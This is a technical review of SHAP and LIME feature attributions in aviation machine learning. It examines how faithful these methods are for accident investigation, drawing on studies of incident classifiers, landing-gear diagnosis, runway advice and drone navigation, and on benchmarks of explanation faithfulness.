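To remove a segment, an analyst must replace it with other values, as with an image. If the analyst replaces five seconds of airspeed with the average from past flights, the record may jump by 20 knots at each end of the segment. The network would then be responding partly to the jumps the analyst created.

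### What the numbers mean

SHAP and LIME both give excess speed a value of 0.3 in the go-around example, but the value means something different in each. In SHAP, it is the average rise in the network's score when excess speed is switched from its reference value to its actual value, taken over the six possible orders of switching the three inputs. In LIME, it is the coefficient of excess speed in the linear model that best fits the network's scores for the eight combinations of reference and actual values.

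Neither number is the effect of removing the excess speed from this flight. That would have lowered the score by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, and the network would not have advised a go-around. Removing only the tailwind would have had the same effect. Removing only the wet runway would have lowered the score to 0.7 and left the advice unchanged. An investigator can test more directly whether one feature was necessary for the advice by changing that feature and running the network again.

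Chen and colleagues explain that marginal Shapley values also describe the effect of changing a model's inputs, not of changing the real-world quantities they represent. For example, a network might receive airspeed, groundspeed and tailwind. SHAP can set the tailwind to zero and leave the groundspeed unchanged, although a real aircraft at the same airspeed would then cross the ground more slowly. The tailwind's attribution would therefore leave out its effect on the network's output through groundspeed.

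Different networks can also give different attributions for the same events. Salih and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict whether airline passengers were satisfied. Three of them correctly classified 84% to 86% of the test passengers, but SHAP ranked type of travel third in importance for two of them and tenth for the other. These rankings could not all be correct about what satisfies passengers, even if each was correct about its own model.

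The same applies to the causes of an accident. Suppose the crew ignored the advice to go around, the brakes failed after touchdown and the aircraft ran off the runway. The network had no input for brake condition, so SHAP would still divide the 0.8 between speed, tailwind and the wet runway. Those numbers could help explain the advice, but the investigator would need evidence from the brakes to explain the overrun.

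## Where SHAP and LIME have been applied in aviation

Most aviation studies that use SHAP or LIME explain a model that analysts trained on past records, such as flight data or accident reports. A few explain a network that controlled an aircraft or advised the people in charge. These few matter most for accident investigation, because an investigator needs to explain the network that was involved in the accident.

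Suppose an airliner lands hard while a neural network is controlling the landing. The airline could train a separate model on 10,000 recorded landings to predict which ones are hard, and SHAP might attribute its prediction for this landing mainly to a high rate of descent. That result would be useful, but it would not explain why the landing network let the aircraft descend so fast, because the airline's model had no part in flying the aircraft. To find out, the investigator would have to apply SHAP to the landing network and the inputs it received.

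In either case, someone has to check that the attributions describe the model correctly. One way is to change the features with the highest attributions, run the model again and see whether the output changes as expected. Many researchers instead ask whether the leading features make sense to an expert, but an expert can reject a correct attribution or accept a wrong one. LIME's explanation of the wolf classifier, which highlighted the snow, looked absurd but was correct. If a model has learned something odd, an attribution that matches expert opinion can be wrong.

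### Models of weather and accident records

In *Explanation of Machine-Learning Solutions in Air-Traffic Management*, Xie, Pongsakornsathien and colleagues (2021) applied SHAP and LIME to a model that predicts aviation incidents and accidents from the day's weather. They combined daily observations from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology with the occurrence database of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The model, XGBoost, summed the results of up to 800 decision trees. Its inputs were the month and 19 weather measurements, such as rainfall, hours of sunshine, the strongest gust and the pressure at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m.

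SHAP and LIME can attribute the prediction only to the weather and the month, because none of these inputs describes the aircraft, its crew or the amount of traffic. If more private pilots fly on sunny days and accidents rise as a result, the model could use sunshine to predict accidents. SHAP could then correctly show how much sunshine contributed to the prediction, even though sunshine did not cause the accidents.

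Xie and colleagues also proposed a display with three modes. It stays silent while the predicted risk is below a safety threshold and prompts the user when the risk rises above it. The user can open the third mode, which shows detailed information, at any time. This fits EASA's later objective that users should be able to ask for more detail when they need it. If the model wrongly predicted a low risk, however, the display would stay silent and the user would have no particular reason to open the details.

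Xie and colleagues compared the two methods and listed unstable results as LIME's disadvantage and long calculation times as SHAP's, although SHAP is quick on tree models. Instability is the more serious fault for an investigation, because investigators can wait for a calculation but cannot easily defend an explanation that changes when someone reruns the method.

In *Explainable Supervised Learning Models for Aviation Predictions in Australia*, Nanyonga, Wasswa and colleagues (2025) trained four models to classify 26,262 ATSB records, covering 20 years, as accidents, serious incidents or incidents. One of the models was a neural network with five hidden layers. Nearly 80% of the records were incidents. At first the models were 73.9% to 75.0% accurate, but none of them correctly identified serious incidents, and the neural network labelled almost every record an incident. SHAP still produced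 a ranking of features for this network, led by latitude and longitude, because a model's scores can vary even when its predicted category stays the same.

To balance the classes, Nanyonga and colleagues used another neural network to generate artificial records of about 16,000 accidents and 17,000 serious incidents. Accuracy then rose to between 95.0% and 99.9%. Latitude and longitude were now among the top four features for every model, and the researchers concluded that balancing the data had led the models to rely on more relevant features.

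Location may instead have led the SHAP ranking because it distinguished artificial records from real ones. The researchers appear to have added the artificial records before splitting the data into training and test sets. These records made up at least four fifths of the accidents and about nine tenths of the serious incidents, but none of the ordinary incidents. If their coordinates were unusual, a model could score well by detecting them. The SHAP ranking would look the same under either explanation, but testing the models on real records alone would help to show which is right.

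### Landing-gear faults

A Cranfield University study, *Integrating Explainable AI into Two-Tier ML Models for Trustworthy Aircraft Landing Gear* (KN, Perrusquia and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a maintenance engineer's work. The researchers simulated a landing gear's hydraulics because real data on in-flight faults are rare. They created 370 failure scenarios involving pump faults, oil leaks, very high temperatures and combinations of these, and added noise to the sensor readings. Their classifier was 97.2% accurate and detected 98.1% of the faults.

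The researchers then explained in detail the diagnosis of a hydraulic pump that was deteriorating at high temperature. The fluid was about 15% hotter than its normal range, and the pump speed had dropped slightly. SHAP attributed a rise of about 0.12 in the probability of a fault to the temperature and another 0.08 to the drop in speed. LIME also picked out these two factors.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME is weak evidence that either is right. Both methods describe the output as a sum of separate contributions, so they can make the same error, as in the go-around example.

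KN and colleagues present the attributions as a way for engineers to identify root causes. However, a second model in their system replaces missing or corrupted readings before the classifier runs. If the pump-speed sensor fails, this model can estimate the speed from other readings, such as hydraulic pressure. SHAP could then attribute part of the diagnosis to a pump speed that no sensor had measured. An engineer would need to know which inputs were estimates before deciding what to inspect.

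The researchers knew which fault they had introduced in each simulated case, so they could check whether each diagnosis was correct. This check does not show why the classifier reached a diagnosis, since a classifier can give the right answer for a poor reason. KN and colleagues say they still need to validate the system on data from real aircraft or test rigs. They also suggest calculating explanations offline where the extra delay would be a problem on board.

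### Hard landings and what the pilots did

Landings are a natural subject for machine learning because airlines record thousands of them for each one that goes wrong. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that used SHAP or LIME in this area. Khattak and colleagues used both to find what affects the severity of wind shear near runways. Midtfjord and colleagues used SHAP to explain predictions of runway conditions. Yang and colleagues used SHAP to study landings in which the aircraft touched down too far along the runway, then worked out from the SHAP charts what the pilots had done.

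Xu and colleagues object that the wind-shear and runway studies explain the surrounding conditions but leave out the pilots' actions. They also note that experts usually have to translate a chart of important features into an account of what happened. Their own system, FlightLLM, uses a large language model to write that account. It doesn't use SHAP or LIME, but its explanations present the same problem of how to check them.

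FlightLLM uses data from the 30 seconds before touchdown. It condenses the data into features such as the time taken to descend the last 20 feet, and labels each feature from "extremely low" to "extremely high". A tree-based model called CatBoost makes a separate prediction. The language model receives the labelled features, CatBoost's prediction and two similar past landings, one hard and one normal. It then classifies the landing and explains its answer.

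FlightLLM's test set contained 704 Airbus A320 flights, 282 of which had landed with a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g. The best versions were 81.56% accurate. One of these, which used DeepSeek-V1, missed more than a third of the hard landings.

Xu and colleagues closely examined one landing in which the aircraft took only 2.25 seconds to descend the last 20 feet. FlightLLM's explanation was that the pilot had probably raised the nose too late and then corrected abruptly. The recorded curves supported this, since the nose came up later than in most normal landings and the pitch commands swung sharply just before touchdown.

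This check is good evidence about the landing but little evidence of how the language model reached its answer. The language model could have followed CatBoost's prediction and then written a plausible account from the labels. CatBoost's predictions had some influence, because accuracy fell to 75.18% when the researchers removed them, yet the explanation of this landing does not mention CatBoost.

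FlightLLM's answer also included the claim that the landing might have counted as normal if the last 20 feet had taken more than 3.5 seconds, the average descent had been gentler and the nose had risen more slowly. Anyone with access to the system could test whether the classification depended on those three figures by changing them and running FlightLLM again.

### A network that recommends runways

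*Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model* (Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP to explain the neural network inside a tool designed to advise air traffic controllers on which runways an airport should use for arrivals and departures. The network learned from historical data through reinforcement learning, without practising on live traffic. Its inputs include the wind, cloud ceiling, visibility, hour of the day and numbers of arrivals and departures.

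The researchers used Kernel SHAP on 300 test cases. For comparison, they also calculated permutation importance by shuffling the values of one feature at a time across many cases and measuring how much the network's accuracy fell.

| Airport | Accuracy | Leading feature by SHAP | Leading feature by permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | 81.78% | Wind | Wind |
| Dallas/Fort Worth | 80.22% | Wind | Wind |
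| Denver | 52.97% | Wind | Hour of the day |

Ebensperger and colleagues argue that similar results from the two methods show that the SHAP results are accurate. By that reasoning, the different results at Denver should cast doubt on the SHAP results there. The researchers instead suggest that the hour matters at Denver because of controllers' preferences and the airport's operating constraints. That may be true, but it does not explain why the two methods disagree about the same network.

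One possible reason is how the researchers combined the attributions. The network receives the hour as 24 yes/no features, which they grouped into four six-hour periods, and the wind as two features, its eastward and northward components. They averaged the attributions in each group instead of summing them. If SHAP gave 0.30 to the current hour, nothing to the other five hours in its group and 0.10 to each wind component, the hour group would average 0.05 and the wind 0.10, although their sums would be 0.30 and 0.20.

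| Group | Sum of attributions | Average of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Two wind components | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The hour contributed more than the wind when the SHAP values were summed, but the wind contributed twice as much as the hour when they were averaged. The explanation also loses its local accuracy when the values are averaged. SHAP and permutation could also disagree because SHAP divides up the network's output, while permutation measures lost accuracy.

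The 24 hour-of-day features cause another difficulty. Normally exactly one of them is 1, but Kernel SHAP switches features separately, so it can give the network an input in which it is both 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., or no time at all. The attributions then depend partly on the network's outputs for inputs that no controller would ever see.

The individual explanations have a more basic gap. In the Charlotte example, the network gave a configuration a score of 0.182, and wind lowered the score most. Ebensperger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which configuration the score was for. If a tool like this had contributed to an accident by recommending a runway with a strong tailwind, the investigator would need attributions for that recommendation, and attributions for an unidentified configuration would not help.

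The researchers judged the Charlotte and Dallas results mainly by whether they matched industry practice, in which wind, cloud ceiling and visibility should matter most. A network trained on controllers' past decisions could well have learned these priorities. But the overall ranking of factors would look just as sensible if the network mishandled one rare combination of wind and visibility, the kind of fault an investigator might be looking for.

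### A network that identifies drones by radio

Haque, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing UAV Security Through Zero Trust Architecture*, trained a neural network to tell from radio signals whether a drone was present and, if so, which of three models it was. The network was 84.59% accurate. It was part of a proposed security system that would use the drone's identity to help decide what access to allow it.

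Before training a model to identify drones, researchers compressed 2,047 radio-frequency measurements into 688 features, each a weighted mixture of the originals. SHAP showed that "feature 0" contributed most to identifying one type of drone and "feature 2" to another. LIME produced similar lists of numbered features for two individual signals.

An operator could do little with these numbers, and even an engineer would first have to work out which radio frequencies make up feature 0. This kind of compression is common because it makes networks faster. Developers who plan to use SHAP or LIME after an accident should therefore record how to convert the compressed features back into physical measurements. Haque and colleagues show the attributions but do not test whether the network depended on the features they highlight.

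### Drones that steer themselves

The closest match to a learned flight function is a neural network that He, Nabil and Song (2020) trained to fly a small four-rotor drone around obstacles in a simulator, described in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*. Ten times a second, the network received a depth image, which gives the distance to objects in view, and six numbers describing the drone's motion and its position relative to the goal. It returned a forward speed, a climb speed and a rate of turn. After training, the drone reached the goal in about 75% of attempts.

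He et al. explained each command with Deep SHAP. Their reference was an image with no obstacles and a drone that had just taken off, 70 metres from its goal and pointing straight at it. The image part of the network ends in a set of maps, each of which responds to a different visual pattern, such as the edge of an obstacle. The researchers calculated a SHAP value for each map's average strength rather than for each pixel. They then added the maps together, weighted by these values, to produce a heat map of the regions that influenced the command.

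The explanations matched what a person would expect of a drone avoiding stones. At the start of one simulated flight, the explanation attributed a right turn to the angle between the drone's heading and the goal. At step 53, the drone slowed, climbed and turned right. The explanation attributed this to the image, and the heat map highlighted the edge of a large stone ahead. Over 20 flights and 2,858 commands, the angle to the goal was the most important feature for steering.

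The system also described each command in words, but these can mislead because they compare the command with the reference command rather than with the drone's actual speed. For the reference input, the network commanded a forward speed of 3.71 metres a second, and the system described a much lower command as "slow down". If the drone were flying at 1 metre a second and the network commanded 2, it would speed up while the explanation read "slow down". An investigator comparing that text with the recorded speed might suspect a fault in the controls when there was none.

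He and colleagues state that some of their explanations do not make sense. They link this to the network's imperfect training, which they plan to improve using the explanations. But a strange explanation can come from a network that relies on the wrong features or from an attribution that misrepresents a sensible network. The researchers judged the explanations by eye, so they could not tell which was the case. Developers who assumed the network was at fault might retrain one that had nothing wrong with it.

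They also flew a drone outdoors, where it avoided a tree. For this flight they retrained the network with a fixed height, two outputs and a maximum speed of 1 metre a second. The network's commands swung back and forth, although they had been smooth in simulation. The researchers attributed this to differences between the simulator and the real world. Their published explanations come from the simulated flights, so they do not cover the swinging commands, which an investigator would most have wanted to understand.

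*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning For UAV* (2022) also uses Deep SHAP. The paper concerns attempts to mislead a drone's guidance network by tampering with its inputs. The researchers chose SHAP over LIME because SHAP has mathematical guarantees of accuracy and consistency. Those guarantees apply in full only to exact Shapley values, which Deep SHAP approximates.

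SHAP is also harder to apply to reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have used SHAP mainly to explain classifiers, which give one output for each input. A drone's network gives a long series of commands, and each one affects the next input. Researchers usually calculate SHAP values at every step and look for an overall pattern. But if a drone hits a tree, the mistaken command may have come three seconds earlier, which is 30 commands before the impact at ten commands a second. SHAP can explain any one of those commands but does not identify which was the mistake.

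The survey also mentions researchers who calculated their SHAP values with XGBoost. If the XGBoost model only approximates the network that controls the drone, those values explain the XGBoost model's outputs, not the network's.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to learned landing functions in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They studied a network that locates a runway in camera images, and separated its internal signals into those that follow the runway's shape and those that follow the general look of the picture. The network's final layer relied almost entirely on the signals for the runway's shape. This evidence about the network's general behaviour is useful for certification, but it does not explain an individual landing.

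### How the researchers checked their explanations

The table compares five of the studies that used SHAP or LIME.

| Study | Model explained | How the researchers checked the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nanyonga and colleagues | Classifiers of accident and incident records | Compared the leading features of four models |
| KN and colleagues | Classifier of simulated landing-gear faults | Compared SHAP with LIME in one case |
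| Ebensperger and colleagues | Network that recommends runways | Compared SHAP with permutation importance and industry practice |
| Haque and colleagues | Network that identifies drones | Reported no check |
| He and colleagues | Network that steers a drone | Judged by eye whether the explanations made sense |

None of the five studies tested an individual attribution by changing the features it ranked highest and running the model again. Ebensperger and colleagues came closest by using permutation importance, which involves running the network on altered inputs. But permutation importance measures the average loss of accuracy over many cases, so it cannot confirm the explanation of a single recommendation.

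Three of the five studies explained a network that was meant to advise or decide, and only one of those networks controlled an aircraft. All five were research projects, not official accident investigations, so none of the researchers had to defend an attribution against a manufacturer or airline with reason to dispute it.

The missing test would often take little computation. He and colleagues' network could run up to 60 times a second on the drone's small onboard computer. They could have erased the edge of the stone from the depth image at step 53, run the network again and compared the two steering commands. If the new command had still been to turn right just as sharply, they would have had good reason to doubt the heat map.

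## Faithfulness: what it is and how it has been tested

The aviation studies do not test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with other good qualities of an explanation or a model.

A hypothetical network advises a go-around when its score reaches 0.5. In its training records, crews went around mostly at night, because the airline flew to its most difficult airports at night, so the network learned to rely on the time of day. One afternoon an aircraft approaches with a 12-knot tailwind, above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The score is 0.3, so the crew get no warning. The brakes fail after touchdown and the aircraft overruns the runway.

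Investigators rerun the network, changing one input at a time. Changing the hour to 11 p.m. raises the score to 0.8, while removing the tailwind lowers it only to 0.28. In a faithful explanation, the afternoon hour would therefore be the main reason for the missing warning.

| Quality | What it means | How it differs from faithfulness in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The explanation seems right to a person | "Speed and descent rate were normal" would convince most pilots, but the network hardly used either. The real reason looks absurd |
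| Stability | Repeat runs or similar inputs give similar explanations | A program that printed "speed and descent rate were normal" for every flight would be perfectly stable |
| Model accuracy | The network's outputs are usually right | The network was wrong on this approach, but an explanation that names the hour is still faithful |
| Causal truth about the accident | The explanation identifies what caused the overrun | The hour explains the missing warning, not the brake failure |

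In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences, such as when a judge relies on a program that predicts reoffending. An investigator who accepted the explanation about speed and descent rate would have no reason to look at the hour, and other aircraft would keep flying with the same fault.

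Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge it would not need the explanation. They also reject tests that compare an explanation with the reasons a person would give for the right answer, since an explanation must account for wrong outputs too.

Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this program, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Similarly, a cockpit trial in which explanations helped pilots would not show that the explanations were faithful.

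Researchers therefore have to test explanations against the model itself. This is difficult because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, there is no true attribution to compare them with. Each test below checks something a faithful explanation should do, but an unfaithful explanation can pass any one of them.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test has four steps:

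1. Rank the features by the size of their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as its average.
3. Run the network again and record how far the output moves.
4. Replace the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking.

If the ranking is faithful, the output should change quickly at first. An insertion test starts from a neutral input and restores the features in the same order. The table shows both tests on the go-around network from the section on how SHAP and LIME work. The network's score is 0.1 + 0.6AB + 0.2C, where A is excess speed, B is the tailwind and C is the wet runway. SHAP gave A and B 0.3 each and C 0.2.

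| Test and order | Start | One feature | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete speed, tailwind, runway | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Delete runway, speed, tailwind | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insert speed, tailwind, runway | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

SHAP's order does better than the order that starts with the runway, because the first deletion lowers the score by 0.6. But the test uses only the order, so attributions of 0.7, 0.09 and 0.01 would get the same result as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Deletion and insertion can also give different results for the same feature. Deleting the excess speed alone lowers the score by 0.6, while inserting it alone changes nothing, because speed matters only together with a tailwind. Such tests assume that parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse.

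A more serious problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike any the network was trained on. Suppose a traffic detector correctly detects a glider with 0.9 confidence. One explanation marks the glider and another marks a cloud. When the researchers cover the glider with a grey patch, the network misclassifies the patch as an aircraft, so its confidence falls only to 0.8. When they cover the cloud, the sharp edges of the patch reduce its confidence to 0.3. The explanation that marks the cloud therefore gets the better score, even if replacing the cloud with another real cloud would have left the confidence at 0.9.

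A poor score can therefore result from the grey patches rather than the explanation. The patches can also make a good score misleading, especially if the explanation method used grey patches to work out the attributions. Realistic replacements, such as real sky from another frame, reduce the problem but take more work. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, notes that researchers often apply removal tests to SHAP and LIME, and describes these tests as severely limited measures of faithfulness.

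### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar inputs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test case and then trains a new network on the altered data. Test cases with deleted features should then no longer be unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on similar ones. If its accuracy drops sharply, the deleted features contained information needed for the task.

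Remove-and-retrain tests can miss a network's reliance on a redundant feature. If a network receives both airspeed and groundspeed, which are nearly equal in calm air, a retrained network can use either one. Its accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network relied entirely on airspeed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the method also favours blurry attributions.

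Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight attribution methods at five levels of removal, with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. This was not feasible on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the paper used a smaller set of images.

The main objection to relying on retraining in an accident investigation is that the retrained network is not the one that was on the aircraft. Retraining can help developers choose an explanation method, but it cannot confirm why the original network gave a particular output.

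### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and computed the explanations again. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful explanation should change. For some methods that explain a decision by highlighting parts of an image, the highlighting hardly changed. These methods were largely tracing the edges of objects, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

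Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is only weak evidence for it, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still misstate what they do. SHAP and LIME would usually pass because they work from the network's outputs, which change when the weights do. Researchers still use the test, and *TempShap* (2026) lists it with deletion scores as a way to assess explanations of time-series forecasts.

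### Models whose reasons are known

Researchers can also build a model that relies on features they know and check whether an explanation method identifies those features. Ribeiro and colleagues did this informally with a wolf classifier they trained to rely on snow. This test works best when the model is simple enough to read.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) applied LIME to models made of explicit rules for credit and loan decisions. If a case matches the explanation of a positive decision, the model should give that case a positive decision too, and a case where it doesn't is a false positive. LIME's false positive rates on three datasets were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, while explanations taken directly from the rules had no false positives.

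A neural network is harder to check this way, because researchers may know the rule behind the data without knowing what the network learned. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) explain the problem in *OpenXAI*. Suppose the right answers depend only on features A and B, but C and D are closely related to them. The network may learn to use C and D and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly named C and D would then fail the test. In a landing network, for example, the right answer might depend on whether the runway is wet, while the network relies on humidity.

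Agarwal and colleagues built artificial data with unrelated features to avoid this. Flight data rarely have unrelated features, since weight, speed, descent rate and flap setting tend to change together.

### Recent results on sensor data

The recent evaluation closest to an aircraft function is *Do RUL explanations hold up?* by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). They trained networks on NASA's C-MAPSS data, which simulate the wear of turbofan engines. Each network received 30 cycles of sensor readings and predicted how many more cycles the engine could run before failure.

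The test covered three kinds of explanation on 40 engines. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each reading along a path from a reference input to the real one. Occlusion blanks out a few readings at a time and records the change in the output. Attention maps show the importance that one type of network, a Transformer, assigns to each moment. In the last two columns, 1 means the two rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated.

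| Explanation | Change in predicted life after deleting the top 20% of readings | Agreement after adding 5% noise | Agreement between two trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 cycles | 0.98 | Not tested |

All three methods were almost equally stable under noise, but deleting the readings that attention ranked highest moved the prediction by only about a third as much. An airline that checked only stability would have missed the difference. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the attention maps came from a different network. Occlusion also had an advantage because it replaces readings with zeros, as the deletion test does. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how far deleting a random 20% of readings would have moved the prediction, so it is unclear how good 35 cycles is.

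The moderate agreement between trainings does not prove that the explanations were wrong, because the two networks may have used the sensors differently. An investigator only has to explain the network that was on the aircraft. But if the manufacturer has retrained it since the accident, explanations of the new version may not apply to the old one.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation SHAP needs by grouping related measurements and stretches of time. The researchers did not run Kernel SHAP, because treating every reading at every moment as a separate feature would have taken too much computation. They scored each method on artificial time series in which the important cells (single readings at single moments) were known. The score was the number of cells that were both highlighted and important, divided by the number that were either. Their method averaged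 0.40, the best result in the comparison, but it still missed many important cells, highlighted many unimportant ones, or both. They caution that the artificial data may have favoured their method, because they built the true patterns from the same kinds of groups.

Some methods make time-series explanations smoother. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) smoothed SHAP values over time for a network that detects falls from a person's joint movements, and the smoothed version scored best on deletion. Smoothing could be riskier on flight data, because a half-second sensor failure might be what an investigator is looking for.

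### Recent comparisons of SHAP and LIME

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests attributions on four datasets of computer-network traffic by replacing features with their averages and measuring how closely the attributions match the resulting changes in the model's output. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares the ranking of features with their measured effects, averaged over many models that perform about equally well. Both studies use a scale on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

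| Data and model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, neural network | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Network traffic, random forest (many decision trees) | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| California house prices, many similar models | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Wine quality, many similar models | 0.29 | 0.31 |

SHAP scored much higher than LIME on the network traffic data, but LIME scored slightly higher on the housing and wine data. Both methods' scores fell by more than half from the housing data to the wine data, although the test was the same. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a good score from another field as evidence about its own network. Even a score of 0.63 is an average, so an individual explanation can still be badly wrong.

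*VARSHAP* (2025) ranked explanation methods across many models and measures, where a lower rank is better. Kernel SHAP had an average rank of 3.74 when it drew its reference data from real cases and 4.86 when it used zeros. Two versions of LIME had average ranks of 5.51 and 5.67. The change in reference data shifted Kernel SHAP's rank by 1.12, which is more than the 0.65 gap between Kernel SHAP with zeros and the better version of LIME.

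Some tests cannot distinguish SHAP from LIME. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that a tree-based model scored about 0.62 with either method, whether the top 3 or the top 82 features were removed. This could mean that both methods found the few features that mattered, or that removing almost anything had the same effect. Removing three random features would have helped to show which.

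SHAP values can also reflect the size of a feature's effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values with the effects of directly changing 116 internal features of a language model. The correlation with the size of the effects was about 0.26 to 0.28, but the study found no reliable relation with their direction. If the same happened with a landing network, SHAP might correctly identify the tailwind as important but be wrong about whether it raised or lowered the risk score.

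### Testing explanations of control policies

A network that flies an aircraft gives thousands of commands, so researchers often test explanations of its decisions by measuring its performance. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the system does. They can also remove the parts marked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

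Suppose a drone reaches its goal on 75 of 100 flights, but on only 30 of 100 when researchers blank out the part of each image that SHAP ranks highest. SHAP has probably found something the network depends on. But the result covers whole flights, so it does not confirm the explanation of a single turn. A drone can make one turn for a strange reason and still reach its goal. It can also fail because the blanked images made it unstable.

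*ReShap* (2026) trained networks to play two Atari games and control a simulated machine, built simpler policies from the SHAP values, and compared their performance with that of the original networks. Equal performance would show that the SHAP values contain useful information, but not that both policies make the same decisions for the same reasons, just as two pilots can land equally well using different cues.

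In one of their results, a network playing the game Ms. Pac-Man kept choosing the same action, and its SHAP values were negligible. A faulty flight-control network that commanded the same climb regardless of its inputs would also have negligible SHAP values, because its output would barely vary, leaving SHAP almost nothing to divide among the features. An investigator could dismiss the small values as unimportant, when the fault was that the network did not respond to its inputs.

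Many researchers still check control policies for plausibility. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) used SHAP on a network that runs industrial air compressors, partly to judge whether the network had learned physically sensible relationships. This check can expose a bad controller only if the SHAP values are faithful.

### What people did when methods disagreed

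Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same direction of effect.

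The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If SHAP's top three are speed, tailwind and runway state, and LIME's are tailwind, speed and weight, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, so here it is 0.

One study compared six explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP and LIME, on several kinds of data. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods on a network that sorted news articles by topic. On a network that recognised objects in photographs, Kernel SHAP and LIME had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. Both methods used the same division of each photograph into patches, which probably raised their agreement. Random sampling was not the main cause of the disagreements, because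 the researchers had increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilised. For a network that used seven features to predict whether defendants would be rated high risk, they ran all 128 combinations of features to get exact Shapley values.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of that seven-feature network and asked which they would rely on. When Kernel SHAP was one of the options, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. The most common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%), that its explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%), and that SHAP and LIME suit tabular data (23%).

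Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was closer to the model. In an accident investigation, the manufacturer and the airline could each choose the explanation that suited them, and investigators could not settle the dispute by intuition.

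*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training networks so that different explanation methods agree more. Reports would then contain fewer conflicting explanations, but developers would still need to test faithfulness separately.

### The OpenXAI benchmark

Agarwal and colleagues released OpenXAI in 2022 so that researchers could compare attribution methods on the same models and data. It covers six methods and includes random attributions as a baseline. For neural networks, it adds small random noise to the top-ranked features and measures the average change in the predicted probability. Explanations that produce larger changes count as more faithful.

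| Data | Random attributions | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| German credit | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| Diabetes | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.074 |
| Heart disease | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.088 |

LIME did better than SHAP on three of the four datasets, and on home-equity loans SHAP was hardly better than random. However, the benchmark favoured methods that measure local sensitivity, because it used small amounts of noise to test how the network responds near the actual input. LIME's settings in OpenXAI also measured local sensitivity, whereas SHAP compares the actual input with a reference that may be far away.

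The same problem affects OpenXAI's results for logistic regression, a model whose weights anyone can read. Agarwal and colleagues treated those weights as the true explanation. On the home-equity data, LIME's feature agreement with the weights was 0.91 and SHAP's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for random attributions.

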